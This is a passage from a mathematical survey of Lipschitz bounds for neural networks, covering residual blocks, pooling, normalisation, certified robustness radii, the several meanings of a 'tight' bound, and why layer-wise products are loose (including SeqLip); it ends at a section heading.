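Luo and colleagues prove a Lipschitz bound for any network whose modules form a graph without cycles and whose nodes add their inputs. The bound multiplies the modules' Lipschitz constants along each path from input to output and sums these products over all paths. Two consecutive residual blocks, whose branches have constants c_1 and c_2, have four paths because a signal can take or skip each branch. The sum is 1 + c_1 + c_2 + c_1 c_2, which equals (1 + c_1)(1 + c_2), the product of the two blocks' bounds.

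If each block's constant comes from the path formula, the block-by-block product equals the sum over paths, because multiplying out the blocks reproduces the full sum. The survey describes the product as significantly tighter, but any improvement requires a better constant for at least one block.

AutoLip, the algorithm of Scaman and Virmaux, computes a bound without listing the paths, of which fifty residual blocks have about 10¹⁵. It goes through the network's operations once, in the order of computation. For each operation, it multiplies each input's bound by the largest derivative with respect to that input and adds the products. Scaman and Virmaux give the example ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x| with ω > 0. Here x/2 has bound 1/2 and ω sin x has bound ω. Neither ln(1 + eᵗ) nor the absolute value has a slope above 1, so the first summand has bound 1/2 and the second 1/2 + ω. The sum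 of these bounds, 1 + ω, is the function's true Lipschitz constant. For a plain chain of layers with ReLUs, AutoLip returns the product of spectral norms.

### Concatenation, pooling and normalisation

Some networks concatenate the outputs of two branches. The squared distances of the branches then add, so if their Lipschitz constants are L_1 and L_2, the combined map has a constant of at most √(L_1² + L_2²). The map x ↦ (x, x), where x is a number, attains this bound, which is √2. For the layer x ↦ (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), the bound is also √2, but the actual constant is 1.

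Max pooling slides a window over its input and keeps the largest entry at each position. If the windows don't overlap, its Lipschitz constant is 1. Gouk and colleagues give 1 for max pooling in general, but overlapping windows can copy one entry into several outputs, which can raise the constant above 1. Avant and Morgansen show that the exact constant is √n, where n is the largest number of windows that share an entry.

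Their example is the signal (1, 1, 4, 2, 3, 2, 1) with windows of three entries that move two places at a time. Max pooling gives (4, 4, 3), because the 4 is the largest entry in two windows. Raising the 4 by 1 changes the output to (5, 5, 3), a distance of √2. In images, a 3-by-3 window that moves two pixels at a time can cover the same pixel four times, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. AlexNet has three such pooling layers, and including them multiplies the bound for the AlexNet weights in the table by 8, from 793,000 to about 6.3 million.

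Batch normalisation divides each feature by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor γ_i. During training, the standard deviation comes from the current batch, so the output for one input depends on the others in the batch. At inference, the layer uses stored averages and is an affine map with a diagonal matrix. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, write the diagonal entries as γ_i / √(σ_i² + ε), where σ_i² is the stored variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of these entries. A feature that hardly varied in training can make this constant large. For example, a variance of 0.0001 with γ_i = 1 and negligible ε gives a factor of 100.

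A normalisation layer often undoes the scaling of the linear layer before it, so the product of their norms can be much larger than the norm of the two layers combined. For example, if the linear layer is diag(10, 0.1) and the normalisation is diag(0.1, 10), each has norm 10 and the product of the norms is 100, but the combined matrix is the identity, which has norm 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that consecutive linear operations form a single linear operation, so power iteration can compute the combined norm directly.

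Other activation functions contribute their own factors to the product bound. Luo and colleagues list Lipschitz constants of 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Standard dot-product self-attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite global Lipschitz constant because its sensitivity grows with the size of its input. A network that contains it therefore has no product bound over all inputs.

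### Switching norms between layers

Gouk and colleagues also apply the argument to the 1-norm (the sum of absolute entries) and the max norm (the largest absolute entry), for which the matrix norms are the largest absolute column sum and the largest absolute row sum. Picking whichever norm is smallest for each layer and multiplying the results does not give a valid bound.

Consider a network with one input, 100 hidden ReLU neurons and one output, where every weight is 1 and every bias is 0. For x > 0 each hidden neuron outputs x, and the output is 100x. The first weight matrix is a column of ones, whose largest row sum is 1. The second is a row of ones, whose largest column sum is 1. The product of these two sums is 1, but the network's Lipschitz constant is 100.

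The mistake is that the two bounds measure the change in the hidden layer in different norms. When the input changes by 0.01, the row sum of the first matrix limits the change in each hidden feature to 0.01. The column sum of the second matrix bounds the output change in terms of the total change across all 100 features, which is 1. Converting from the max norm to the 1-norm multiplies the bound by the number of features, here 100, which makes it correct and exact. The two spectral norms are 10 each, so the Euclidean bound is also 100, with no conversion.

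Converting a max-norm bound on n features to a Euclidean bound can loosen it by a factor of up to √n. The same factor arises at the input, with n now the number of input values, when an attacker may change every pixel value by a limited amount. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, and √3072 is about 55, so a guarantee for Euclidean changes up to 0.5 covers changes of only about 0.009 in every value at once.

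### Least input change and the margin certificate

Read backwards, the product bound limits how little the input can change if the features change by a given amount. If the features at layer k move by a distance D, then

‖x − x'‖ ≥ D / (s_k ... s_1).

In networks A and B, the input must change by at least 0.2 to move the layer-2 features by 1.2. A change of 0.2 is enough in A, for example from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1), but in B the true minimum is 0.4.

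Applied to the output scores, the same reasoning extends the earlier two-class guarantee to a network that computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest one. Let L be the product bound for the whole network, including the output layer, and let the margin m be the highest score minus the second highest. Then no input closer than

m / (√2 L)

can change the predicted class. Avant and Morgansen prove this by finding the shortest move of the score vector that produces a tie. It lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2, which is a distance of m/√2. An input change shorter than m/(√2 L) moves the scores less than that.

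For example, we can attach to network A an output layer with no bias and rows w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.8, 0.6). At the input (1, 1), the features are (6, 1), the scores are 6 and 5.4, and the margin is 0.6. The spectral norm of the output layer is √1.8 ≈ 1.342, so L = 6 × 1.342 ≈ 8.05. The certified radius is 0.6 / (1.414 × 8.05) ≈ 0.053.

Tsuzuku and colleagues give a sharper version that treats the output layer exactly. Only differences between scores matter, and the difference between scores t and i changes by at most ‖w_t − w_i‖ times the feature distance at the last hidden layer. If t is the predicted class and L' is the product bound up to that layer, the radius is the smallest value, over the other classes i, of

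(score t − score i) / (L' ‖w_t − w_i‖).

In the example, w_1 − w_2 = (0.2, −0.6) has length 0.632, so the radius becomes 0.6 / (6 × 0.632) ≈ 0.158, three times the first value. The second version never gives a smaller radius than the first, because ‖w_t − w_i‖ is at most √2 times the norm of the output layer.

The closest input at which the two scores tie is (0.6, 1.2), 0.447 away. Even the sharper certificate covers only about a third of that distance, although the product bound for network A's features is exact. The score difference depends mostly on the second feature, and A stretches only the first.

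The certified radius depends on the margin m relative to the bound L, so a large L is not harmful in itself. Multiplying the output layer, including any bias, by 10 multiplies both m and L by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged. For ordinary networks, though, the ratio of m to L is small. Avant and Morgansen trained a seven-layer network that classified handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. The product bound gave a certified radius of 0.00051 for their test image and 0.00039 for an image given to a similar network trained on small colour photographs. Tsuzuku and colleagues remark that earlier certificates of this kind were orders of magnitude smaller than the rounding of pixel values in stored images.

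### Growth with depth

If every layer has the same spectral norm s, the product bound after k layers is sᵏ.

| Layers | s = 0.9 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 1 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1 | 58 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1 | 3,325 |
| 50 | 0.0052 | 1 | 6.4 × 10⁸ |

With norms of 0.9 (first column), distances must shrink. After 50 layers, two inputs one unit apart have features at most 0.0052 apart, and any later layer can distinguish them only by that small difference. With norms of 1.5 (last column), the features may spread by a factor of up to 6.4 × 10⁸, but they need not spread at all.

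Capping each layer's norm at λ caps the Lipschitz constant of a d-layer network at λᵈ, so a cap of 2 on each of three layers allows a constant of up to 8. Gouk and colleagues enforce such a cap during training. After each update, they scale any weight matrix whose norm exceeds λ back down to norm λ.

Gouk's team tested the constraint on 1,000 samples of the function sin x + cos(19x)/5, using two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. With λ = 1, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The slope of sin x never exceeds 1, so the constraint doesn't rule out a good fit to that term. The trained networks still missed even the general shape of sin x, which the team attributed to how the optimisation proceeded. Larger values of λ gave closer fits.

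In deep networks trained without such a cap, depth has the largest effect on the product bound, because each layer multiplies it by another factor. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed the bound for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier with skip connections. Before training, it was already of order 10²⁷, far above any stretch they measured on images. Spread evenly over 50 layers, that is a factor of only about 3.5 per layer.

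## What "tight" means, and where the product bound is tight

Kuang and colleagues prove that the product bound is tight for a single layer, but they also list seven earlier works that describe it with words such as "conservative" and "extremely loose". These claims are compatible because "tight" can mean at least four things. P_k denotes the product s_1 s_2 ... s_k.

- A pair attains the bound: two distinct inputs have features at layer k exactly P_k times as far apart as the inputs.
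- The bound is exact for a network: P_k equals the true Lipschitz constant of h_k, so the tightness ratio is 1.
- The bound is unimprovable from norms alone: no smaller number computed only from s_1, ..., s_k is a valid bound for every network with those norms.
- The bound is correct up to a constant factor: for every network in some class, P_k is at most C times the true constant, with the same C throughout the class.

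The first two claims are about one network with particular weights and biases. The third is about all networks that share a list of norms, and one network whose true Lipschitz constant equals the product of those norms proves it. The fourth depends on the class. All norms below are positive, since a layer with norm zero has constant features, which makes the bound trivial.

### Why attained and exact coincide

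If a pair attains the bound, the true constant is at least P_k. It is never more than P_k, so the bound is exact.

The converse fails for functions in general. The function tanh has slope 1 at 0 and a smaller slope everywhere else, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but it brings any two distinct numbers closer together. The ratio of output distance to input distance is 0.9967 for the inputs −0.1 and 0.1 and 0.99997 for −0.01 and 0.01, and it approaches 1 without reaching it as the inputs approach 0. A piecewise linear function can behave the same way if it has infinitely many pieces, for example with slopes 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

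A ReLU network has finitely many affine pieces, and its true constant is the largest spectral norm among their Jacobians, so some region has a Jacobian J whose norm equals the true constant. If the bound is exact, that norm is P_k, and two nearby points in the region that differ along the top right singular vector of J attain it. Splittgerber proves the maximum formula for every continuous piecewise linear network, so "the bound is exact" and "some pair of points attains the bound" are also equivalent for networks with max pooling or leaky ReLUs.

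The argument holds only if the domain is the whole input space. The region with the largest Jacobian norm may contain no realistic input, so a bound can be exact for an image classifier and still be far above every ratio of feature distance to input distance measured between images.

### No smaller bound follows from the norms

Take any positive numbers s_1, ..., s_L. Let e_1 be the vector with 1 in its first entry and 0 elsewhere, and set

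W_k = s_k e_1 e_1ᵀ, b_k = 0.

This matrix has s_k in its top-left corner and zeros everywhere else, so its spectral norm is s_k. Now take two inputs on the positive first axis, x = a e_1 and x' = a' e_1 with a > a' ≥ 0. Each layer multiplies the first entry by s_k, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged because it is non-negative. Hence h_k(x) = P_k a e_1, h_k(x') = P_k a' e_1, and

‖h_k(x) − h_k(x')‖ = P_k (a − a') = P_k ‖x − x'‖.

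The same pair attains equality at every layer from 1 to L. Any formula that gives less than P_k for some list of norms therefore fails as a bound for the network above with those norms. For example, the sum of the norms is not a valid bound, because for norms 2 and 3 it gives 5, while the network stretches distances by a factor of 6.

The construction works for any layer widths. The zeros in the matrices are not essential, because replacing W_k with a diagonal matrix that has s_k first and smaller positive entries after it gives the same distances and makes every matrix invertible. In a convolutional layer with stride 1, the same effect comes from a kernel whose only non-zero weight is s_k, placed at the centre and connecting the first input channel to the first output channel.

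The eight norms that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet multiply to about 793,000. An eight-layer network with one neuron per layer and those norms as weights stretches distances by exactly that factor, so no bound that uses only the eight norms can be smaller. AlexNet's own Lipschitz constant may still be much smaller.

Whether a bound is unimprovable depends on what information it uses. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) follows the product of norms with a coarser bound for networks with one output. It uses only the largest absolute weight w, the input dimension d and the widths d_1, ..., d_L of the hidden layers:

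true constant ≤ product of norms ≤ w^(L+1) √d d_1 d_2 ... d_L.

For 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and weights no larger than 0.1, this gives 2,800. Most networks of that shape have a much smaller product of norms. But no smaller bound can be guaranteed from the layer sizes and the weight limit alone, because a network with every weight equal to 0.1 and no biases stretches distances along (1, 1, ..., 1) by exactly 2,800.

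### What knowing the activation adds

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the product bound can be overly conservative because it holds for every activation with Lipschitz constant 1 and ignores that the ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. If we know only the norms of the weight matrices, this slope restriction can't improve the bound, because the extremal network above is itself a ReLU network. It helps only if we also know how the matrices interact.

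Network B from the discussion of composition, with W_1 = diag(2, 1) and W_2 = diag(1, 3), illustrates the difference. If we know both matrices but only that the activation between them is nonexpansive, the activation could be a rotation by 90 degrees. Layer 1 sends e_1 to 2e_1, the rotation turns this into 2e_2, and layer 2 sends it to 6e_2, so the product bound of 6 is exact. The same argument works for any two matrices, because some rotation or reflection carries the top left singular vector of the first to the top right singular vector of the second. So when we know only that the activations are nonexpansive, knowing the matrices doesn't improve the product bound. Accordingly, the general bound of Combettes and Pesquet reduces to the product of norms when the activations are assumed only to be nonexpansive.

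A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so in network B the coordinate that layer 1 doubles is always the one that layer 2 leaves unchanged. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 3, whatever the biases.

### A ball in which every pair attains the bound

In the extremal network, only pairs that differ along the first axis attain the bound. With other weights, every pair in a ball can do so. An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix that preserves all lengths, such as a rotation or a reflection. Let all layers have n neurons and n inputs, let W_k = s_k Q_k with Q_k orthogonal, and consider inputs x of length at most R. Write **1** for the vector of n ones, put c_0 = 0 and c_k = P_k R **1**, and choose the biases

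b_k = c_k − W_k c_(k-1).

Then, for every x in the ball and every k,

h_k(x) = P_k Q_k ... Q_1 x + c_k.

The proof is by induction. If the formula holds at layer k − 1, the pre-activation at layer k is P_k Q_k ... Q_1 x + c_k. The first term has length at most P_k R, so none of its entries is below −P_k R. Adding c_k raises every entry by P_k R, so they are all non-negative and the ReLU leaves them unchanged. Since orthogonal matrices preserve lengths, the features of any two points in the ball are exactly P_k times as far apart as the points themselves.

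Take two layers with s_1 = 2 and s_2 = 3, let both orthogonal matrices be the rotation by 90 degrees that sends (p, q) to (−q, p), and let R = 1. The biases are (2, 2) and (12, 0). In the unit disc the features are

h_1(p, q) = (2 − 2q, 2 + 2p) and h_2(p, q) = (6 − 6p, 6 − 6q).

The inputs (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are 0.707 apart, and their layer-2 features, (3, 6) and (6, 3), are 4.243 apart, six times as far. But outside the disc, the inputs (2, 0) and (3, 0) both have the features (0, 6).

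The bound is thus exact for a large set of pairs, but only where the network is affine. With square layers, this is also the only way for every pair in a ball to attain the bound. Every direction must then be a top right singular vector of W_1, so its singular values are all equal and W_1 is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. All neurons in layer 1 must also be active, and the same reasoning applies to W_2 and each later matrix. Kuang and colleagues prove a related result for networks without activations. If square matrices multiply to the identity, the product of their norms is 1 exactly when each matrix has condition number 1, meaning its largest and smallest singular values are equal.

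### The equality condition

The extremal network and the orthogonal one satisfy the same condition, which characterises all ReLU networks for which the bound is exact.

The product bound at layer k is exact if and only if some open region with activation pattern D_1, ..., D_k, and some unit vector v, meet the following requirements:

1. The vector v is a top right singular vector of W_1.
2. The vector u_1 = W_1 v / s_1 is zero at every inactive neuron of layer 1, so that D_1 u_1 = u_1.
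3. The vector u_1 is a top right singular vector of W_2, and u_2 = W_2 u_1 / s_2 is zero at every inactive neuron of layer 2.
4. The same holds at each later layer, through layer k.

The condition is sufficient because the region's Jacobian J = D_k W_k ... D_1 W_1 maps v to P_k u_k, which has length P_k. Layer 1 maps v to s_1 u_1, layer 2 maps that to s_1 s_2 u_2, and so on. Any two points of the region that differ by a multiple of v therefore attain the bound, provided the segment joining them stays inside the region.

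For the other direction, suppose the bound is exact. Some region then has a Jacobian J of norm P_k, and some unit vector v satisfies ‖Jv‖ = P_k. Follow v through the layers by setting a_0 = v and a_j = D_j W_j a_(j-1). At each layer,

‖a_j‖ = ‖D_j W_j a_(j-1)‖ ≤ ‖W_j a_(j-1)‖ ≤ s_j ‖a_(j-1)‖.

The length starts at 1 and ends at P_k. If either inequality were strict at any layer, the final length would be less than P_k, so both are equalities at every layer. Equality in the second means that a_(j-1), scaled to length 1, is a top right singular vector of W_j. Equality in the first means that the inactive entries were already zero, as required. If layer k is an output layer without a ReLU, the same proof applies with D_k equal to the identity.

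Scaman and Virmaux note that equality requires every activation layer to map the first singular vector of one matrix to the first singular vector of the next. They add that an activation can do little to achieve this, because its Jacobian is diagonal and can only shrink individual entries. Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019), in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, consider two linear layers without an activation and call the required alignment "highly unlikely".

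Two networks with the same norms show how much the alignment matters. In both networks, W_1 has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), all biases are zero, and layer 2 is a single neuron. The top left singular vector of W_1 is (1, 3)/√10.

If the second weight matrix is the row (1, 3), its top right singular vector is also (1, 3)/√10. The two matrices have norms √45 and √10, so the product bound is 21.21. The inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) have layer-2 features 30 and 60. Their distance grows from 1.414 to 30, which is a factor of 21.21 and equals the bound.

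If the second matrix is (3, −1), it has the same norm as (1, 3) but is perpendicular to it. Where both neurons of layer 1 are active and 5p − 5q is positive, the layer-2 feature is 5p − 5q and the stretch is 7.07. The true constant is higher, at 9, because the ReLU can remove the second neuron's negative contribution. For example, that neuron is inactive at the inputs (1, −2) and (2, −2), which are 1 apart and have features 9 and 18. The tightness ratio is 0.424.

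The second network also shows that the norm of the matrix product W_2 W_1, here 7.07, is not a valid bound for ReLU networks in general. Combettes and Pesquet prove that it is valid when all weights are non-negative. If the biases are also zero, positive inputs never give a negative pre-activation, so whether the product bound is exact depends only on the alignment of the singular vectors.

#### Checking neighbouring layers is not enough

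A weaker test looks only at neighbouring layers. Sanyal and colleagues write that the bound for a network is tight only when the norm of each product of two neighbouring Jacobians equals the product of their norms. This is necessary but not sufficient. Consider three layers without biases,

W_1 = diag(2, 1), W_2 = diag(1, 1), W_3 = diag(1, 2).

W_2 W_1 and W_3 W_2 both have norm 2, equal to the product of their factors' norms. The product of all three matrices is diag(2, 2), which has norm 2, while the product bound is 4. Layer 2 scales every direction equally, so it is aligned with both of its neighbours, but layers 1 and 3 stretch different directions most. Equality in the product bound requires a single vector that is stretched by the full norm at every layer, and no such vector exists here.

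### Pairs that attain the bound lie on an affine segment

Suppose x and x' attain the bound at layer k, and let z be any point on the segment between them. By the triangle inequality and the product bound,

‖h_k(x) − h_k(x')‖ ≤ ‖h_k(x) − h_k(z)‖ + ‖h_k(z) − h_k(x')‖ ≤ P_k ‖x − z‖ + P_k ‖z − x'‖ = P_k ‖x − x'‖.

The first and last expressions are equal, so every step is an equality. In Euclidean space the triangle inequality is an equality only when the middle point lies on the segment between the other two. Therefore h_k(z) lies on the segment from h_k(x) to h_k(x'), at a distance from h_k(x) proportional to ‖x − z‖, so h_k is affine along the segment from x to x'.

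The same pair also attains the bound at every earlier layer, because a distance below the bound at layer j would lead to a distance below the bound at layer k. All the feature maps h_1, ..., h_k are therefore affine along the segment. Each neuron's pre-activation is either constant or non-negative along the whole segment, by the condition for a single ReLU to preserve a distance.

Therefore, any two points on the segment also attain the bound, no matter how close together they are.

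No ReLU network attains a positive product bound for every pair of inputs in the whole space. Such a network would have to be affine along every segment, and therefore affine everywhere. But features after a ReLU are never negative, and an affine function on the whole space that is never negative is constant. A constant map gives all inputs the same features, so it cannot attain a positive bound. The bound can still be exact for a network that is not affine everywhere, because exactness requires only one suitable segment. For example, the extremal network with a single non-zero weight per layer has a kink at inputs whose first entry is 0.

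### The tightness ratio never rises with depth

Let L_k be the true Lipschitz constant of h_k and r_k = L_k / P_k its tightness ratio. The layer-wise bound gives L_k ≤ s_k L_(k-1), and P_k = s_k P_(k-1). Dividing the first by the second gives

r_k ≤ r_(k-1).

Measured as a ratio, the bound never gets tighter with depth, so if it is exact at layer k, it is exact at every earlier layer. The table shows the ratio at each layer of four networks.

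| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 1), then diag(1, 1), then diag(1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), then the row (3, −1) | 1 | 0.424 | |
| two inputs and seven activation patterns, from the background section | 0.707 | 0.592 | |
| ReLU(1000x), then ReLU(−1000y) | 1 | 0 | |

For the network with seven patterns, the product bound is already loose at layer 1, because the top singular direction requires two neurons with pre-activations q and −q to be active together, which never happens. In the last network, from Kuang and colleagues, the first layer produces only non-negative numbers y, so the second neuron is never active. The output is therefore 0 for every input, although the product bound is a million. Adding more layers would leave the ratio at 0.

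Adding a layer cannot raise the ratio of the true constant to the bound, but it can shrink the difference between them. Suppose the bound is 6, the true constant is 3, and the next layer has norm 0.1. The new bound is 0.6 and the new constant is at most 0.3, so the difference falls from 3 to between 0.3 and 0.6, while the ratio is still at most 0.5.

*Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (2018) notes that every composition step can add slack, and suggests constraining each layer's Lipschitz constant to below 1 so that the product does not explode. This constraint limits the size of the bound but not how loose it is. For example, multiplying one layer's weights and bias, and every later bias, by 0.1 divides both the true constant and the product bound by 10, so their ratio does not change.

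The same reasoning applies to blocks of consecutive layers. If layers 1 to j have ratio r, and layers j + 1 to k, taken as their own network, have ratio r', then the whole network has a ratio of at most r r', because the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants. A single ReLU layer has a ratio of at least 0.707, but ten successive blocks with ratios of 0.707 limit the whole network's ratio to at most 1/32, however the blocks are aligned.

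### Correct up to a constant factor

A single ReLU layer's ratio never falls below 1/√2, so its norm overestimates its Lipschitz constant by at most a factor of √2, whatever its width and biases. For two layers, no constant bounds the overestimate, even if the second layer has no ReLU.

Kuang and colleagues prove this with a network that has one input, an even number d of hidden neurons and one output. Every weight into the hidden layer is 1, and the weights out of it alternate between −1 and 1. Both weight matrices have norm √d, so the product bound is d. If every bias is 1, the neurons cancel in pairs and the output is always 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, each pair contributes a slope of −1 for inputs between −1 and 1, and the true Lipschitz constant is d/2.

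The product bound can also be loose when the true constant is not zero, as a mixture of the two choices shows. Suppose one pair of neurons has biases 1 and −1 and all the others have bias 1. Only that pair contributes, so the true constant is 1. With 100 hidden neurons, the weights and the bound of 100 stay the same, but the true constant is 0, 1 or 50 depending on the biases. In the mixed case, the ratio of the true constant to the bound is 1/d, which becomes arbitrarily small as d grows.

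Some other bounds are known to be tight up to a constant factor for narrower classes of networks. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) proves upper and lower bounds on the true constant of random ReLU networks. These match up to an absolute constant for shallow networks. For deep networks, they match up to a factor that grows exponentially with depth but only logarithmically with the ratio of width to input dimension. The paper calls the deep bounds tight at fixed depth up to that logarithmic factor, so the meaning of "tight" here also depends on what is held fixed.

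Jordan and Dimakis prove a limit on approximating Lipschitz constants when the 1-norm or the max norm measures the input. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate these constants to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network's description. Under that assumption, replacing the product bound with another formula that is quick to compute would still give a bound that is far off for some networks. Their theorem does not cover the Euclidean norm, but the alternating network shows directly that the product bound can be loose in that norm.

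### Is the composed bound tight?

The statement "composed layer-wise bounds are tight" thus has a different truth value in each sense.

| Meaning of "tight" | One ReLU layer | Two or more layers |
|---|---|---|
| A pair attains the bound, or equivalently the bound is exact | True for some networks, including every one with a square invertible matrix | True only for networks that meet the equality condition |
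| Unimprovable from norms alone | True for every norm | True for every list of norms |
| Correct up to a constant factor | True, with factor √2 | False |

The product bound is tight without qualification only in the sense that no smaller bound can be derived from the layer norms alone. Proving this requires just one network that attains the bound for each list of norms. The proof does not show how close the bound is for any other network with the same norms.

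## Why the product bound is loose for most networks

The product bound is exact only if every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can, and all the neurons that carry that direction are active at the same input. Most choices of weights and biases don't meet both conditions. A quantity that lies between the true Lipschitz constant and the product bound helps show how much each condition contributes to the gap.

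Let P be the product bound for the weight matrices W_1, ..., W_k, and let M be the largest spectral norm of

W_k D_(k-1) W_(k-1) ... D_1 W_1

over every choice of zeros and ones on the diagonals of the matrices D, including activation patterns that no input produces. The formula omits D_k because switching off neurons in the last layer cannot raise the norm. The true constant is a maximum over only the patterns that occur on open regions, so

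true constant ≤ M ≤ P.

M depends only on the weights, and it is the largest true constant that these weights can have under any biases. To see this, consider an activation pattern that gives M. At the input 0, the pre-activations of layer 1 are just its biases, so a bias of 1 for each neuron that should be active and −1 for each of the others produces the right pattern there. The biases of layer 2 can then give its pre-activations the required signs, and so on through the network. No pre-activation is 0, so the pattern holds in a small ball around the input 0, and the true constant equals M. So any slack between M and the true constant is due to the biases, while the slack between P and M depends only on the weights.

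### Misaligned singular vectors

In network B, with W_1 = diag(2, 1) and W_2 = diag(1, 3), the layers stretch different coordinates the most, so P is 6 but M is only 3.

The general case is simplest when each matrix has one large singular value and the rest are negligible. Let u be the top left singular vector of W_1 and w the top right singular vector of W_2. Both have one entry per hidden neuron. The norm of W_2 D_1 W_1 is then

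s_1 s_2 |sum of w_i u_i over the active neurons|.

The sum is largest in absolute value when the active neurons are all those with a positive product w_i u_i, or all those with a negative one. Suppose there are four neurons and u = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. If w = (1, 1, 1, −1)/2, the products are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4. They add up to 0.5 with every neuron active, and switching off the fourth raises the sum to 0.75. If w = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, the vectors are perpendicular and the full sum is 0, but the sum is 0.5 when only the first two neurons are active. So M is 0.75 P for the first w and 0.5 P for the second.

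Scaman and Virmaux calculate this factor for random directions. If u and w are independent and uniformly distributed over unit vectors, the largest sum of the products uᵢwᵢ over any subset of the n neurons tends to 1/π ≈ 0.318 as n grows. To prove this, they draw the entries of two vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution and divide each vector by its length. The absolute value of a Gaussian entry averages √(2/π), so the absolute value of a product of two averages 2/π. By symmetry, the positive products contribute half of this, or 1/π per neuron. Their sum is therefore about n/π, and dividing by the two lengths, each about √n, leaves 1/π.

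Without a ReLU, the corresponding factor would be |w·u|, which is typically around 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 neurons. Switching off the neurons whose terms in w·u cancel the others therefore recovers part of the lost stretch.

#### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux turn this observation into an upper bound called SeqLip. M itself is hard to compute, because the number of patterns doubles with each neuron. SeqLip handles one activation layer at a time. It writes each weight matrix as W_k = U_k Σ_k V_kᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and splits each inner Σ_k into two square roots, one for the activation layer on either side. Each activation layer then contributes the factor

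largest value of ‖S_(k+1) V_(k+1)ᵀ D_k U_k S_k‖ over all patterns D_k,

where S_k is the square root of Σ_k for inner matrices and Σ_k itself for the first and last. SeqLip is the product of these factors. It always lies between M and P, and with two weight matrices it equals M.

With three or more matrices, SeqLip can miss a misalignment between layers that are not adjacent. For example, the true constant for the matrices diag(2, 1), diag(1, 1) and diag(1, 2) is 2. The middle matrix is aligned with both of the others, so SeqLip multiplies two factors of 2 and returns 4, the same as the product bound.

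For layers of up to about 20 neurons, Scaman and Virmaux try all the activation patterns, up to roughly a million per layer. For wider layers they search by gradient ascent, which came within 1% of the maximum wherever they could check. Gradient ascent can miss the maximum and return too small a value, so for wide layers the result is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound.

#### The factor of 1/π per activation layer

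If every top singular vector is random and the second singular values are negligible, each activation layer contributes a factor of about 1/π. A network with K weight matrices has K − 1 activation layers, so SeqLip is about P/π^(K−1), where P is the product bound. For five linear layers, SeqLip is smaller than P by a factor of about π⁴ ≈ 97.

The assumption about the second singular values matters a great deal. Sanyal and colleagues expand the product of two matrices into a sum over pairs of singular directions, one from each matrix. Only the top pair matters if the other singular values are tiny, but otherwise the other pairs add stretch of their own. Scaman and Virmaux prove a version of their result that allows for this. Let r be the ratio of the second singular value to the first, taken to be the same for all layers, and let m be the largest sum for the top pair, here 1/π. Each activation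 layer then contributes a factor of at most

√((1 − 2r) m² + 2r + r²).

The table gives the improvement over P that this formula guarantees for five wide layers with random singular vectors.

| Ratio r of second to first singular value | Guaranteed improvement over P |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97 |
| 0.01 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.41 or more | none |

At r = 1, all the singular values of each matrix are equal, so each square matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. Every direction is then a top singular direction, so misalignment cannot occur and M equals P.

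Scaman and Virmaux call the improvement in the 1/π setting the best one can hope for, and note that singular vectors in real networks are not independent across layers. The improvement was much smaller for their trained networks. On two-dimensional synthetic data, with 20 neurons per layer, SeqLip lowered the bound for a four-layer network from 33.0 to 21.5, a factor of 1.5 compared with the ideal π³ ≈ 31. For a ten-layer network, it lowered the bound by a factor of 7.8, compared with an ideal of about 30,000.

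### Neurons that cannot be active together

The absolute value function is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its weight matrices are the column (1, −1) and the row (1, 1), each with spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, but the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) use this network in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* to show the limits of multiplying layer norms.

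The slack for |x| comes entirely from misalignment, since the vectors (1, −1) and (1, 1) are perpendicular. The two neurons are never active at the same input, but this doesn't cause the slack, because if both were active, their contributions of 1 and −1 to the slope would cancel. M is therefore 1, and no choice of biases can raise the true constant above 1.

Changing one sign in the output layer isolates the other cause:

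ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

The product bound is still 2 and the true constant is still 1, but the singular vectors now align perfectly. If both neurons were active, the slope would be 1 + 1 = 2, so M is 2. With zero biases, the two neurons are never active together. If both biases are 1, both neurons are active between −1 and 1, where the output is 2x, so the product bound is exact.

Huster and colleagues give another network whose true Lipschitz constant is 1 but whose maximum over all activation patterns is 2, again because two hidden neurons cannot both be on.

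In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, this kind of slack can occur only if the rows of W_1 are linearly dependent. If the rows are independent, the equation W_1 x + b_1 = c has a solution for every vector c, so every activation pattern occurs whatever the biases are, and M equals the true constant. The rows are always dependent when the layer has more neurons than inputs, as in a layer with one input and two neurons.

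### Biases that decide whether neurons cancel

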